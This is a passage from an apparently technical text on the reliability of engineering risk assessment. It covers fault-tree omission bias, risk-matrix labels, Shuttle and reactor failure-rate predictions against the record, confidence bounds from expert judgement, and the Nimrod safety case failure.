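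### Branches missing from a fault tree

The way an analyst presents a hazard can influence how people judge it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), demonstrated this with a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Its main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures to start would belong to each branch.

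Some people saw the full tree and others saw a version with three branches removed. Anyone who noticed that the ignition branch was missing, for example, should have moved ignition failures to "all other problems". People with the full tree put about 8% of failures in that category. In one of the shortened versions, the missing branches accounted for another 39%, so the category should have grown to about 47%, but it grew to only 14%.

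Experienced mechanics did better than lay people, but they too underestimated what was missing. Their "all other problems" category grew by only about half as much as it should have. Engineers who review a fault tree for a rare explosion may do worse, since they have less experience of explosions than mechanics have of cars that won't start.

The experiment measures consistency between groups rather than accuracy, because the researchers calculated the 47% from other people's estimates, not from breakdown records. But if two groups judge the same cars and one doesn't know that several common causes are missing from its list, at least one group must be wrong about how much the listed causes explain.

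Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a cause more important when the tree divided it into two branches. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects. An analyst who replaces "operator error" with "operator misreads gauge" and "operator ignores alarm" may therefore make operators seem more to blame without adding evidence against them.

Later experiments confirmed the omission effect and examined its causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations:

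- People do not think of causes that are absent from the tree (availability).
- They think of a missing cause but assign it to one of the remaining branches (ambiguity).
- They assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility).

To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the tree's origin was, asked people to list causes, and observed how they sorted causes into branches. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity could add to the problem. Telling reviewers that a tree may be incomplete therefore does little for those who cannot think of the missing cause. Having them write down their own causes before they see the tree would probably help more.

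*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but still did not fully adjust for the omitted branches. This agrees with the result for the mechanics. An expert reviewer is therefore useful, but is not a reliable check on completeness.

### Words and labels for probability

Many matrices use words such as "unlikely" for their rows, and people interpret these words differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied this using sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes a guide to what its probability words mean. Readers' interpretations differed from the guide even when they had it in front of them. Budescu and colleagues recommended giving a number alongside the word. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk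 analysis* (2009) cites this work as a reason to doubt that definitions alone can fix a scoring method.

Designers of risk matrices can at least avoid words that people confuse with each other. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, surveyed students to find suitable terms. Jensen and colleagues repeated the survey with people who had at least two years of experience related to workplace safety. The earlier recommendations for severity, likelihood and extent of exposure needed only minor changes, but the probability terms needed improvement.

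Well-chosen words make the order of the rows clear, but not how far apart the rows are in probability. If one engineer takes "unlikely" to mean one in ten and another takes it to mean one in a thousand, they can choose the same row even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. They may not discover this, because the completed matrix will show them in agreement.

Numerical labels can also mislead. The 2017 version of the UK's National Risk Register labelled its likelihood categories 1 to 5, although each category covered probabilities about five times as high as the one below it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments that tested different matrix designs with 2,699 members of the British public. In the second, some participants saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers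 told both groups that each level was five times the previous one.

The participants then answered 18 questions in which they compared risks, such as which of two flood defences would reduce a risk more. Those given labels from 1 to 5 got 7.6 right on average, and those given labels from 1 to 625 got 10.4. The difference remained large when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer by reading the ratio directly from the 1 to 625 labels. People with those labels did slightly worse on simple questions about where a risk was on the scale, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar.

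Changing the shape of the matrix had much less effect. Sutherland and colleagues tested a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner. The UK adopted this design for its 2020 register, according to the Winton Centre's leaflet *The Risk Matrix*. In the first experiment, people who used it scored slightly but significantly higher than those who read a short paragraph. People who used a standard matrix did not score significantly higher than those who read the text.

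Most of these participants were not professional risk managers, who might know that the scale is not linear, but experts can misread logarithmic scales too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic. Relabelling the rows takes almost no effort, so a company whose matrix covers several orders of magnitude has little reason to keep the labels 1 to 5.

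## Expert predictions compared with what later happened

When one professional scores a pipe replacement at 1 and another scores it at 20, an experiment can show that they disagree but not which is closer to the truth. Finding that out requires comparing predictions with a count of actual failures, which few people have done. Rae and colleagues searched for evidence on the accuracy of quantified risk assessments and found very little. One author claimed that fault trees underestimate risk, often by many orders of magnitude, but based this on another writer's hypothetical remark. Rae and Alexander describe the same gap in a review of eight studies that compared experts' risk estimates with lay people's. The studies showed that the groups gave different answers, but none measured which group was more accurate.

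### Hospital incidents missing from the analysis

Shebl and colleagues compared the two hospital antibiotic analyses, which had differed greatly, with the hospitals' own incident reports. They found 52 reports about vancomycin or gentamicin from January 2006 to January 2009. After they excluded reports outside the scope of the comparison, such as those involving children or dialysis patients, 22 remained.

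Thirteen of the 22 incidents were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. Neither team had listed an omitted dose, although both had considered a dose given at the wrong time. A HAZOP team would probably have identified omitted doses quickly, because applying the guide word "no" to "give the dose" describes exactly that failure.

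The teams understood how the hospitals used the drugs but overlooked a common failure in the process. A researcher who followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks saw the same main steps that the teams had drawn.

The teams met in 2009, after the incidents, so this was not a true forecast. They could have found the omitted doses by searching the hospitals' database, and Shebl and colleagues recommend that future teams use such records. The sample is also small. If 13 of 22 incidents were foreseen, the long-run share of incidents foreseen could plausibly be from about 36% to 79%.

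The teams' scores did not match the reports either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' frequencies could still have been right, because hospital staff report only a small fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a reporting system caught about 6% of the adverse events found in patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. A monthly failure happens 36 times in three years, so at those rates the database would contain about two reports of it, or none.

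Under-reporting is a much weaker excuse for leaving omitted doses off the list, because staff did report them. It might exaggerate their share of all incidents, if a blank on a drug chart is easier to notice than a wrong dose, but they should still have been listed.

The severity scores are harder to compare because staff recorded what had happened to one patient, while the teams scored what could happen. Staff recorded no harm or minor harm, and the teams mostly gave scores from five to seven out of ten. If a failure kills one patient in a thousand, nearly every report of it will describe a patient who survived.

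### The Space Shuttle

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* records estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and NASA's managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

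Estimates for the main engines alone also varied. Engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The managers again said 1 in 100,000.

The range safety officer had estimated the risk from the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters by counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that great care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. Even a risk of 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight, because each Shuttle had two boosters. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A booster failure then destroyed Challenger on the 25th Shuttle flight.

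A Poisson calculation shows how strongly two losses count against each estimate. If an event is rare, happens independently each time, and is expected m times over the whole record, the chance of seeing it exactly k times is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of loss per flight was wrong by any reasonable standard. At that rate, the expected number of losses in 135 flights is 0.00135, and the chance of two or more is less than one in a million. At 1 in 100, the expected number is 1.35, and the chance of two or more is 39%.

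The right figure is much harder to determine. For each number of events observed, the table gives a standard 95% confidence interval for the expected number.

| Events observed | Expected number could be | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 14 |

Two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any average risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight. A short record can refute a wildly optimistic estimate, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 200. A record with no events cannot refute even the most optimistic estimate, which is why demonstrating reliability requires long failure-free runs.

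The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 seems to fit this record well, but Feynman collected it after the Challenger accident, when they may have been less optimistic than before. The later flights are a fairer test. NASA lost one Shuttle in the next 110 flights, close to the 1.1 losses expected at a risk of 1 in 100. But NASA had redesigned the Shuttle by then, so it was not quite the vehicle the engineers had judged.

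NASA later recalculated the risk at earlier stages of the programme, using what it had learned in thirty years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. An earlier press account by collectSPACE gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, so even the retrospective estimate changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had revealed its main causes.

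If 1 in 12 is right, the engineers were too optimistic by a factor of about eight, and NASA was slightly lucky. At that risk, an average of two Shuttles would be lost in 25 flights, although the chance of losing at most one is 37%. Formal studies had not been consistently more accurate than the engineers. Benjamin and colleagues show earlier predictions of 1 in 35, 1 in 131 and 1 in 234, and one study that gave a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

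NASA's 2009 risk model put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues point out in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that this agrees well with the two losses in the 129 flights up to then, or 1 in 65. The agreement is weak evidence that the model could predict losses, since its makers knew about both accidents when they built it. The 1 in 65 is also an average over flights with very different risks, while the model describes the improved Shuttle of 2009.

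### Reactor core damage

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full assessment of its kind, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for American power reactors. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with the worldwide record of three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate.

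The prediction implies 0.75 expected accidents in 15,000 reactor-years and, by the same Poisson formula, a 4% chance of three or more. This is fairly strong evidence that the prediction was too low for the world's reactors, but only one of the three accidents happened in the United States, and the study was not meant to describe a Soviet reactor.

The comparison also depends on what counts as an event. A 2016 report from the US nuclear regulator, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues), collects several published counts. The table compares three of them with the count by Benjamin and colleagues.

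| What the analysts counted | Events | Reactor-years | One event per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged cores, including early and experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 years |
| A stricter list, with three reactors at Fukushima | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 years |
| Core-melt accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 5,000 years |
| Reactors with Fukushima's type of containment only | 3 | 1,900 | 630 years |

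Fukushima can count as one event or three, depending on the question. One tsunami disabled all three reactors, so counting them as independent failures would make the evidence against the 1975 prediction look far stronger than it is. But someone who wants to know how many reactors will be ruined should count all three.

Siu and colleagues object to all such averages because averaging treats different reactors as interchangeable. Even among American boiling-water reactors, the estimated frequency of core damage varies between plants by a factor of about 20. Operators have also changed their plants since the accidents, partly in response to them. Analysts should not assign Fukushima's tsunami risk to a reactor on an inland site with several well-separated emergency generators.

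This is a sound objection to using the average for a particular plant. It is less convincing as a defence of the assessments, because people can say after every accident that the plant was unusual and that engineers have since fixed the problem. If every accident is explained away like this, the accident record cannot be evidence for or against the method. *Disowning Fukushima* argues that public accounts of the disaster let risk assessors distance themselves from it with such explanations.

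In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) argue that nobody can know a reactor's failure rate to the level regulators require. Engineers usually measure reliability by watching many similar machines in service. For reactors, they have to infer it from tests of components and models of how those components interact. A very low predicted rate is credible only if the chance of a serious mistake in the tests and models is at least as low.

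The designers of the Westinghouse AP1000 predicted one core melt in 2.4 million reactor-years. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, there would be an 85% chance that a hundred of these reactors would all run for forty years without a core melt.

Downer and Ramana also argue that gaps in engineers' knowledge make a reactor less reliable as well as harder to assess, because designers and assessors depend on the same understanding. This seems right as a warning, but engineers can protect against things they cannot quantify. A bridge designer who is unsure of the load can use more steel, and a reactor designer can put a strong containment building around the core. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that anyone knows the risk is "one in 2.4 million" than to believe the reactor is dangerous.

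### Crews in a simulator

Human error is one of the few parts of these assessments that researchers can test by experiment. In the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, fourteen operator crews dealt with simulated reactor accidents in a control room at Halden in Norway. Teams of analysts separately predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions and what would cause them difficulty. In a later American study, more than one team used the same method, which helps separate differences between analysts from differences between methods.

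Although fourteen crews are a lot to assemble, they are too few to estimate a small probability of failure precisely. If none of them fails at an action, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. That result would be consistent with both a prediction of 1 in 20 and a prediction of 1 in 1,000. Such experiments are better for testing whether analysts can tell hard actions from easy ones, and whether crews struggle for the reasons predicted. The crews also know they are in a simulator and probably expect something to go wrong.

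Analysts can use simulator results to correct an estimate as well as test it. NASA's analysts had calculated the chance of a fatal crew error during the Shuttle's return as 1 in 910. They revised it to 1 in 1,220 after including data from real landings and simulators.

### Wrong numbers and missing causes

A prediction can fail because the analyst gave a cause the wrong frequency or left it out of the analysis. Evidence from nuclear plants suggests that wrong frequencies are the smaller problem. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates analysts used were generally consistent with operating records, and that the calculated reliability of whole safety systems was reasonably consistent with experience for four of the five types compared. The events that start accident sequences are common enough to count, and where early analysts relied on expert judgement for their frequency,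 the estimates turned out to be too high.

Of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known type of risk. They note that poor control-room instruments contributed to Three Mile Island, and that operators at Chernobyl took harmful actions of a kind that analysts did not then model. Counting only Fukushima gives one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the 1975 prediction of one in 20,000. This match is weaker evidence for the prediction than it appears, because a single event is compatible with a very wide range of rates and the analysts classified the accidents after they had happened. Some people would also classify Fukushima as an underappreciated risk.

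Benjamin and colleagues made a similar calculation for the Shuttle. They took the risks that the two accidents had exposed and replaced them with their later, lower values. They concluded that a detailed assessment just before Challenger would have found only about a fifth of the true risk. The share was about a tenth for early Soviet rockets of the Soyuz family and about a third for the American Atlas. It was nearly all for Delta, because its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also explain that risk models underestimate early failures because they usually describe a mature rocket.

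The two kinds of error are sometimes hard to separate. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA knew that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the boosters and had listed this as a hazard, but it misjudged what the erosion meant. On one flight the gas had eaten a third of the way through a seal's radius. Because tests had shown that a seal failed only when cut through a whole radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood what was happening.

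Human mistakes are especially easy to leave out of predictions. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, attribute much of the optimism in the Shuttle studies to this omission. They describe an error that no table of component failure rates would include. A Titan rocket tumbled in 1999 because someone had entered a zero instead of a one in a software constant, and the people checking the software missed it.

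Williams and colleagues asked experts to score a rocket programme on human causes of failure, such as insufficient testing. For the Titan IV with a Centaur upper stage, the scores gave a 4.46% chance of failure, against an observed rate of 6.67%. The total was roughly right, but it is weak evidence that the experts could predict failures, because the programme had already ended and their scores for the individual causes differed considerably from the record.

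More data can correct a wrong frequency, but better data on gauges will not reveal a cause that nobody has considered. Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for such causes, based on how similar programmes turned out. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, a tight schedule and a hierarchical management, they would add about four times the calculated risk. To meet a limit of one accident in 100,000 years, the company's calculated risk would have to be no more than one in 500,000 years.

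Most of the data come from spaceflight, so the factor of four is a rough guide at best for a fuel depot. Someone also has to judge which description fits the project, and managers who rush a design and ignore their engineers may not describe themselves that way.

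## What uncertain judgement does to a safety case

Engineers who write requirements, design safeguards and plan tests usually take the hazard list and the risk ratings as given. A mistake in either carries over into their work, which still looks sound if the list and ratings are assumed to be correct. The safety case combines all this work, so even a thorough one can be wrong.

### How one judgement spreads

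Suppose the depot's HAZOP team never considers that an operator might send a delivery to the wrong tank. Nobody writes a requirement to prevent it, so nobody designs a safeguard or plans a test. The company can still truthfully say that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. That claim is much weaker than it sounds, because independent teams often list quite different hazards.

Analysts also leave out some causes on purpose, to keep a fault tree manageable. Strigini points out that they need to judge the total probability of everything they discard. A hundred discarded events, each with a one in a million chance, add up to one in 10,000, which may be more than the target for the whole system.

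If the team finds the hazard but rates it too low, the company will do less checking. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, has levels that run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would be minor. Rushby (2017) counts the objectives developers must meet at each level and how many require independence, meaning that the developers cannot check their own work.

| Level | Objectives | With independence |
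|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Moving from level A to level C removes only nine objectives but 25 of the 33 independent checks. An analyst who rates a hazard too low therefore also removes many of the checks that might have caught the resulting faults. Car companies face a similar risk because specialists can disagree by several levels about the ASIL for one event.

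A reasonable estimate can mislead if the safety case gives it as a single number. Rae and colleagues give the example of an aircraft system that may fail dangerously at most once in a million flight hours. Analysts who estimate 0.8 failures in a million hours will report that the system meets this limit, but it doesn't if the true rate is more than 25% above their estimate. Estimates from the teams that studied the ammonia store often differed by a factor of 10 to 100, so a 25% margin gives very little assurance.

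### The cost of a small doubt

An expert who is unsure of a failure probability can still work out how likely the next demand is to fail. It is the average of the possible values, weighted by how strongly the expert believes each one. Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that the probability of an accident is one in 10 million, but thinks that otherwise it is one in 100:

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

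The result is 10,000 times the figure the expert thinks is probably right. The result would hardly change if that figure were zero, because nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

Most experts cannot say what the probability would be if they were wrong. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out what follows if an expert will say only one thing: "I am 1 − x sure that the probability of failure on demand is at most y." The least favourable belief that fits this statement puts all the confidence exactly at y, and all the doubt on a system that fails every time. The average is then

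(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For a claim of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 99% | 1 in 99 |
| 99.91% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 5,000 |

The doubt x counts as much as the claim y and is usually far larger. If an expert strengthens the claim from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million but is still only 95% sure of it, the worst case stays at about 1 in 20.

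Engineers who are fairly confident that a system's failure probability is 1 in 10,000 sometimes claim 1 in 1,000 to be safe, and treat that claim as certain. To justify it by this formula, they would need to be 99.91% confident of the 1 in 10,000 figure. If the system had to achieve 1 in 100,000, they would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that an expert would express so much confidence, or that anyone would believe one who did.

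### The most likely value and the average

The same problem appears, less drastically, when the expert does describe a whole range of values. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled such a belief with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure probability follows a bell curve. If the curve has centre μ and standard deviation σ (in natural logarithms), the most likely value is e^(μ − σ²) and the average is e^(μ + σ²/2), so

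average = most likely value × e^(1.5σ²)

Suppose the most likely value is 0.003, near the middle of the SIL 2 band, and σ is 0.9. The average is 0.003 × e^1.215, or about 0.01, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. The expert is only about 67% confident that the system achieves SIL 2 or better. A narrower or wider belief with the same peak gives very different results:

| σ | Most likely value | Average | Confidence in SIL 2 or better |
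|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 42% |

The average exceeds the peak because the range is lopsided. A probability cannot fall below zero, but it can easily be ten times higher than expected. Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the calculations with another lopsided distribution, so the exact shape matters less.

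This can change a decision, as the invented depot shows. Without an automatic shut-off, the expected rate of fatal explosions there is 0.0029 a year, and the limit is 0.00001. An engineer who puts the shut-off's most likely failure probability at 0.003 would calculate 0.0000086 explosions a year and conclude that the depot is just within its limit. But if σ is 0.9, the average failure probability is 0.01, which gives almost 0.00003 explosions a year, nearly three times the limit.

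Bloomfield and colleagues also asked twelve experts, all familiar with safety systems, to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. The experts heard a presentation, asked for more information, saw what the others had asked for and then discussed their decisions. Three still doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident of SIL 2 or better, yet the average of their beliefs about the failure rate was still 0.01. The experiment supports using a lopsided distribution, but it can't show whether the three doubters were right.

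IEC 61508 defines a SIL by the average probability of failure, but its 1998 edition does not specify how confident anyone must be that a system has reached its SIL. It requires 70% confidence for some hardware failure data. In the example above, a belief that just met this 70% requirement would have an average close to the edge of the band.

Many assessors already allow for this informally. If the evidence points to SIL 2 but they have doubts, they treat the system as SIL 1. Bloomfield and colleagues think a claim should fall further, perhaps by two levels, if it rests mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a standard's procedures. This seems a sensible precaution, although the two-level figure is itself a judgement and does not come from failure records.

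### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

One objection to the bound is that nobody who has built and tested a shut-off seriously believes there is a 5% chance that it will fail every time. Bishop and colleagues accept this objection and call the bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone.

An expert could answer the objection by limiting how wrong the claim might be. If the failure probability is certainly no more than 100 times the claimed 1 in 10,000, then 95% confidence gives

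0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

That is about 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 20. The expert then has to defend the factor of 100, which Bloomfield and colleagues expect to be hard. Strigini suggests that the evidence may already be in the company's files, because safety analyses often contain facts that nobody uses once the main claim seems proven. An engineer might be able to show that even if the main claim of 1 in 10 million is wrong, the probability is no worse than 1 in 10,000. In Strigini's earlier example, this "backup claim" would reduce the average from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

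Testing also helps, and surprisingly quickly. A system that always fails would fail its first test, so a single success rules out the worst possibility. Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst-case average for an expert who claims at most 0.0005 and then sees the system work correctly on every test:

| Demands without failure | Expert 90% confident at the start | Expert 99% confident at the start |
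|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

After ten successes, the most damaging possibility is a system that fails about once in eleven demands, which is often enough to raise the average but still leaves a fair chance of passing all ten tests. The table also shows that testing makes the expert's exact confidence less important. The worst case for the less confident expert is about ten times that for the other before any tests, but only about twice as high after fifty successes. This is useful when nobody knows whether an expert who says 99% should have said 90%.

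However long testing continues, it cannot bring the worst case below the original claim of 0.0005, because the calculation places none of the expert's belief on smaller values. The worst case can fall below that if the expert thinks the system may have no faults. If 90 of the 99 percentage points of confidence are belief in a perfect system, a hundred successes reduce the worst case to 0.00008. The expert would still need evidence for that 90%, but Bishop and colleagues think engineers would find it easier to argue that a simple, formally verified program is perfect than that a complex one has a tiny failure rate.

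These figures apply only to the next demand, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using them to calculate the chance of surviving many future demands. The tests must also resemble real use, and the checker must notice every failure. Under those conditions, 4,602 successes give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. An assessor who thinks there is a 90% chance that the conditions hold gets 89% confidence (0.9 × 0.99) from the same tests.

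British nuclear regulators faced such doubts in the early 1990s while licensing the Sizewell B reactor. Its main protection system relied on software that was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. They reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system that did not use software. The regulators accepted the lower claim, and extensive testing after licensing supported it with high confidence.

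The outcome was good, but Bishop and colleagues report that it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. A British study group later discussed a principle that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, to match the existing one that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not formally adopted the confidence principle when Bishop and colleagues wrote, although the nuclear regulator's 2006 principles require independent work to build confidence in a safety system.

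### The Nimrod safety case

At Sizewell, the experts' doubts changed the claim. In another British case, people who expected a system to be safe did not examine its most serious hazard.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, then exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the causes. Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

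The Nimrod's safety case was drawn up between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems did the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, which turned the work into a paperwork exercise.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct was among them. The company still gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

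Thirty years of flying was weak evidence that this hazard was tolerable. If the rate of such fires is constant, thirty years without one gives 95% confidence only that the fleet will have fewer than about one every ten years. But the rate had probably changed, because the manufacturer fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and the air force began flying the aircraft more intensively in the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was being prepared, a similar duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

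It is hard to say how much of the failure came from expecting the aircraft to be safe, because Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, rushed work, budget cuts and constant reorganisation. The conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident was reached with hindsight, and one accident cannot show how many other safety cases are as bad.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard much the same complaints. Witnesses criticised both safety cases written by outside consultants and auditors who followed paper trails without checking what happened on the railway.

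### Arguing that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that the problem lies partly in the task itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away evidence that it is not. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis.

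Haddon-Cave largely shares this diagnosis and calls many safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". An engineer who starts a diagram with the claim "the system is safe" and divides it into smaller claims, each with its evidence, already knows what the answer should be. The safety researcher Tim Kelly, whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, adds that a large coloured diagram can make its makers and readers overconfident. Kelly also describes the "apologetic" safety case, in which developers admit that something doesn't work as intended and explain why this is acceptable, since a redesign would cost too much.

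Even so, Haddon-Cave considered safety cases invaluable if used properly, and proposed changing them rather than abolishing them. He recommended calling them "Risk Cases", keeping them short and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. Kelly and John McDermid, also of the University of York, had suggested a similar change of aim. They thought a safety case should be an argument that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe, and should show where the controls are inadequate.

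Another defence of safety cases is that someone must eventually decide whether to use the system. Searching for hazards cannot settle this alone, because a good team can always find another way for something to go wrong. Someone has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a written argument at least gives others something to challenge. This answers the argument for abolishing safety cases, but it does not remove the bias of the people who write them.

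Renaming safety cases may not change much. According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* still uses the old name, and defines a safety case as a compelling case that an aircraft and its supporting systems are safe. It also reports that safety cases too often stored evidence without connecting it to the claim.

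### Reviewers and counter-arguments

The obvious remedy is to have the work checked by an outsider, who has less reason to defend the design. Under the British nuclear principles, which Bishop and colleagues quote, a team independent of the supplier should examine the finished software, the way it was produced and the test programme.

Independent review achieves little if the reviewer does not look closely. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, who signed off the work without reading it. Many audits check only whether the company followed its procedure. Kelly's list of common traps includes a shortage of people skilled at challenging an argument, which is a different skill from building one. Reviewers who share the engineers' training and sources may miss what the engineers missed, just as teams that started from the same diagram have missed the same things.

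Reviewers will probably find more flaws if their task is to defeat the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make this part of their method in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They assess whether a case is logically sound, how probable its claims are, what risks remain and how well it withstands objections. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which roughly means being justifiably sure that no further information would overturn the conclusion.

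At the depot, for example, the safety case might claim that the alarm is independent of the tank gauge. A reviewer would ask what could make this false. The two might share a power supply, or the same technician might calibrate both with the same faulty instrument. The company would then have to rule out each possibility, change the design or record the remaining risk. Unanswered objections like these are much harder to overlook than a vague feeling that the alarm figure is optimistic.

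There is little direct evidence that asking reviewers to defeat a safety case, rather than approve it, reduces confirmation bias. Ayoub and colleagues proposed that reviewers should state separately how far each piece of evidence is sufficient and how far it is insufficient. They reported that this helped, but they had only preliminary experience with it. A fair experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with known mistakes in it, ask one group to approve it and the other to defeat it, and count the mistakes each group found.

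### Attempts to calculate confidence in an argument

A safety case may contain thousands of claims and pieces of evidence, each open to doubt. Several researchers have proposed methods for calculating how much confidence these justify in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway tested twelve such methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, in which each claim's probability depends on the claims beneath it. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which represent belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, and one took a weighted average.

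For each of the twelve methods, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine methods. They could not reproduce an example for two of the others, and the third's example was unsuitable for the test.

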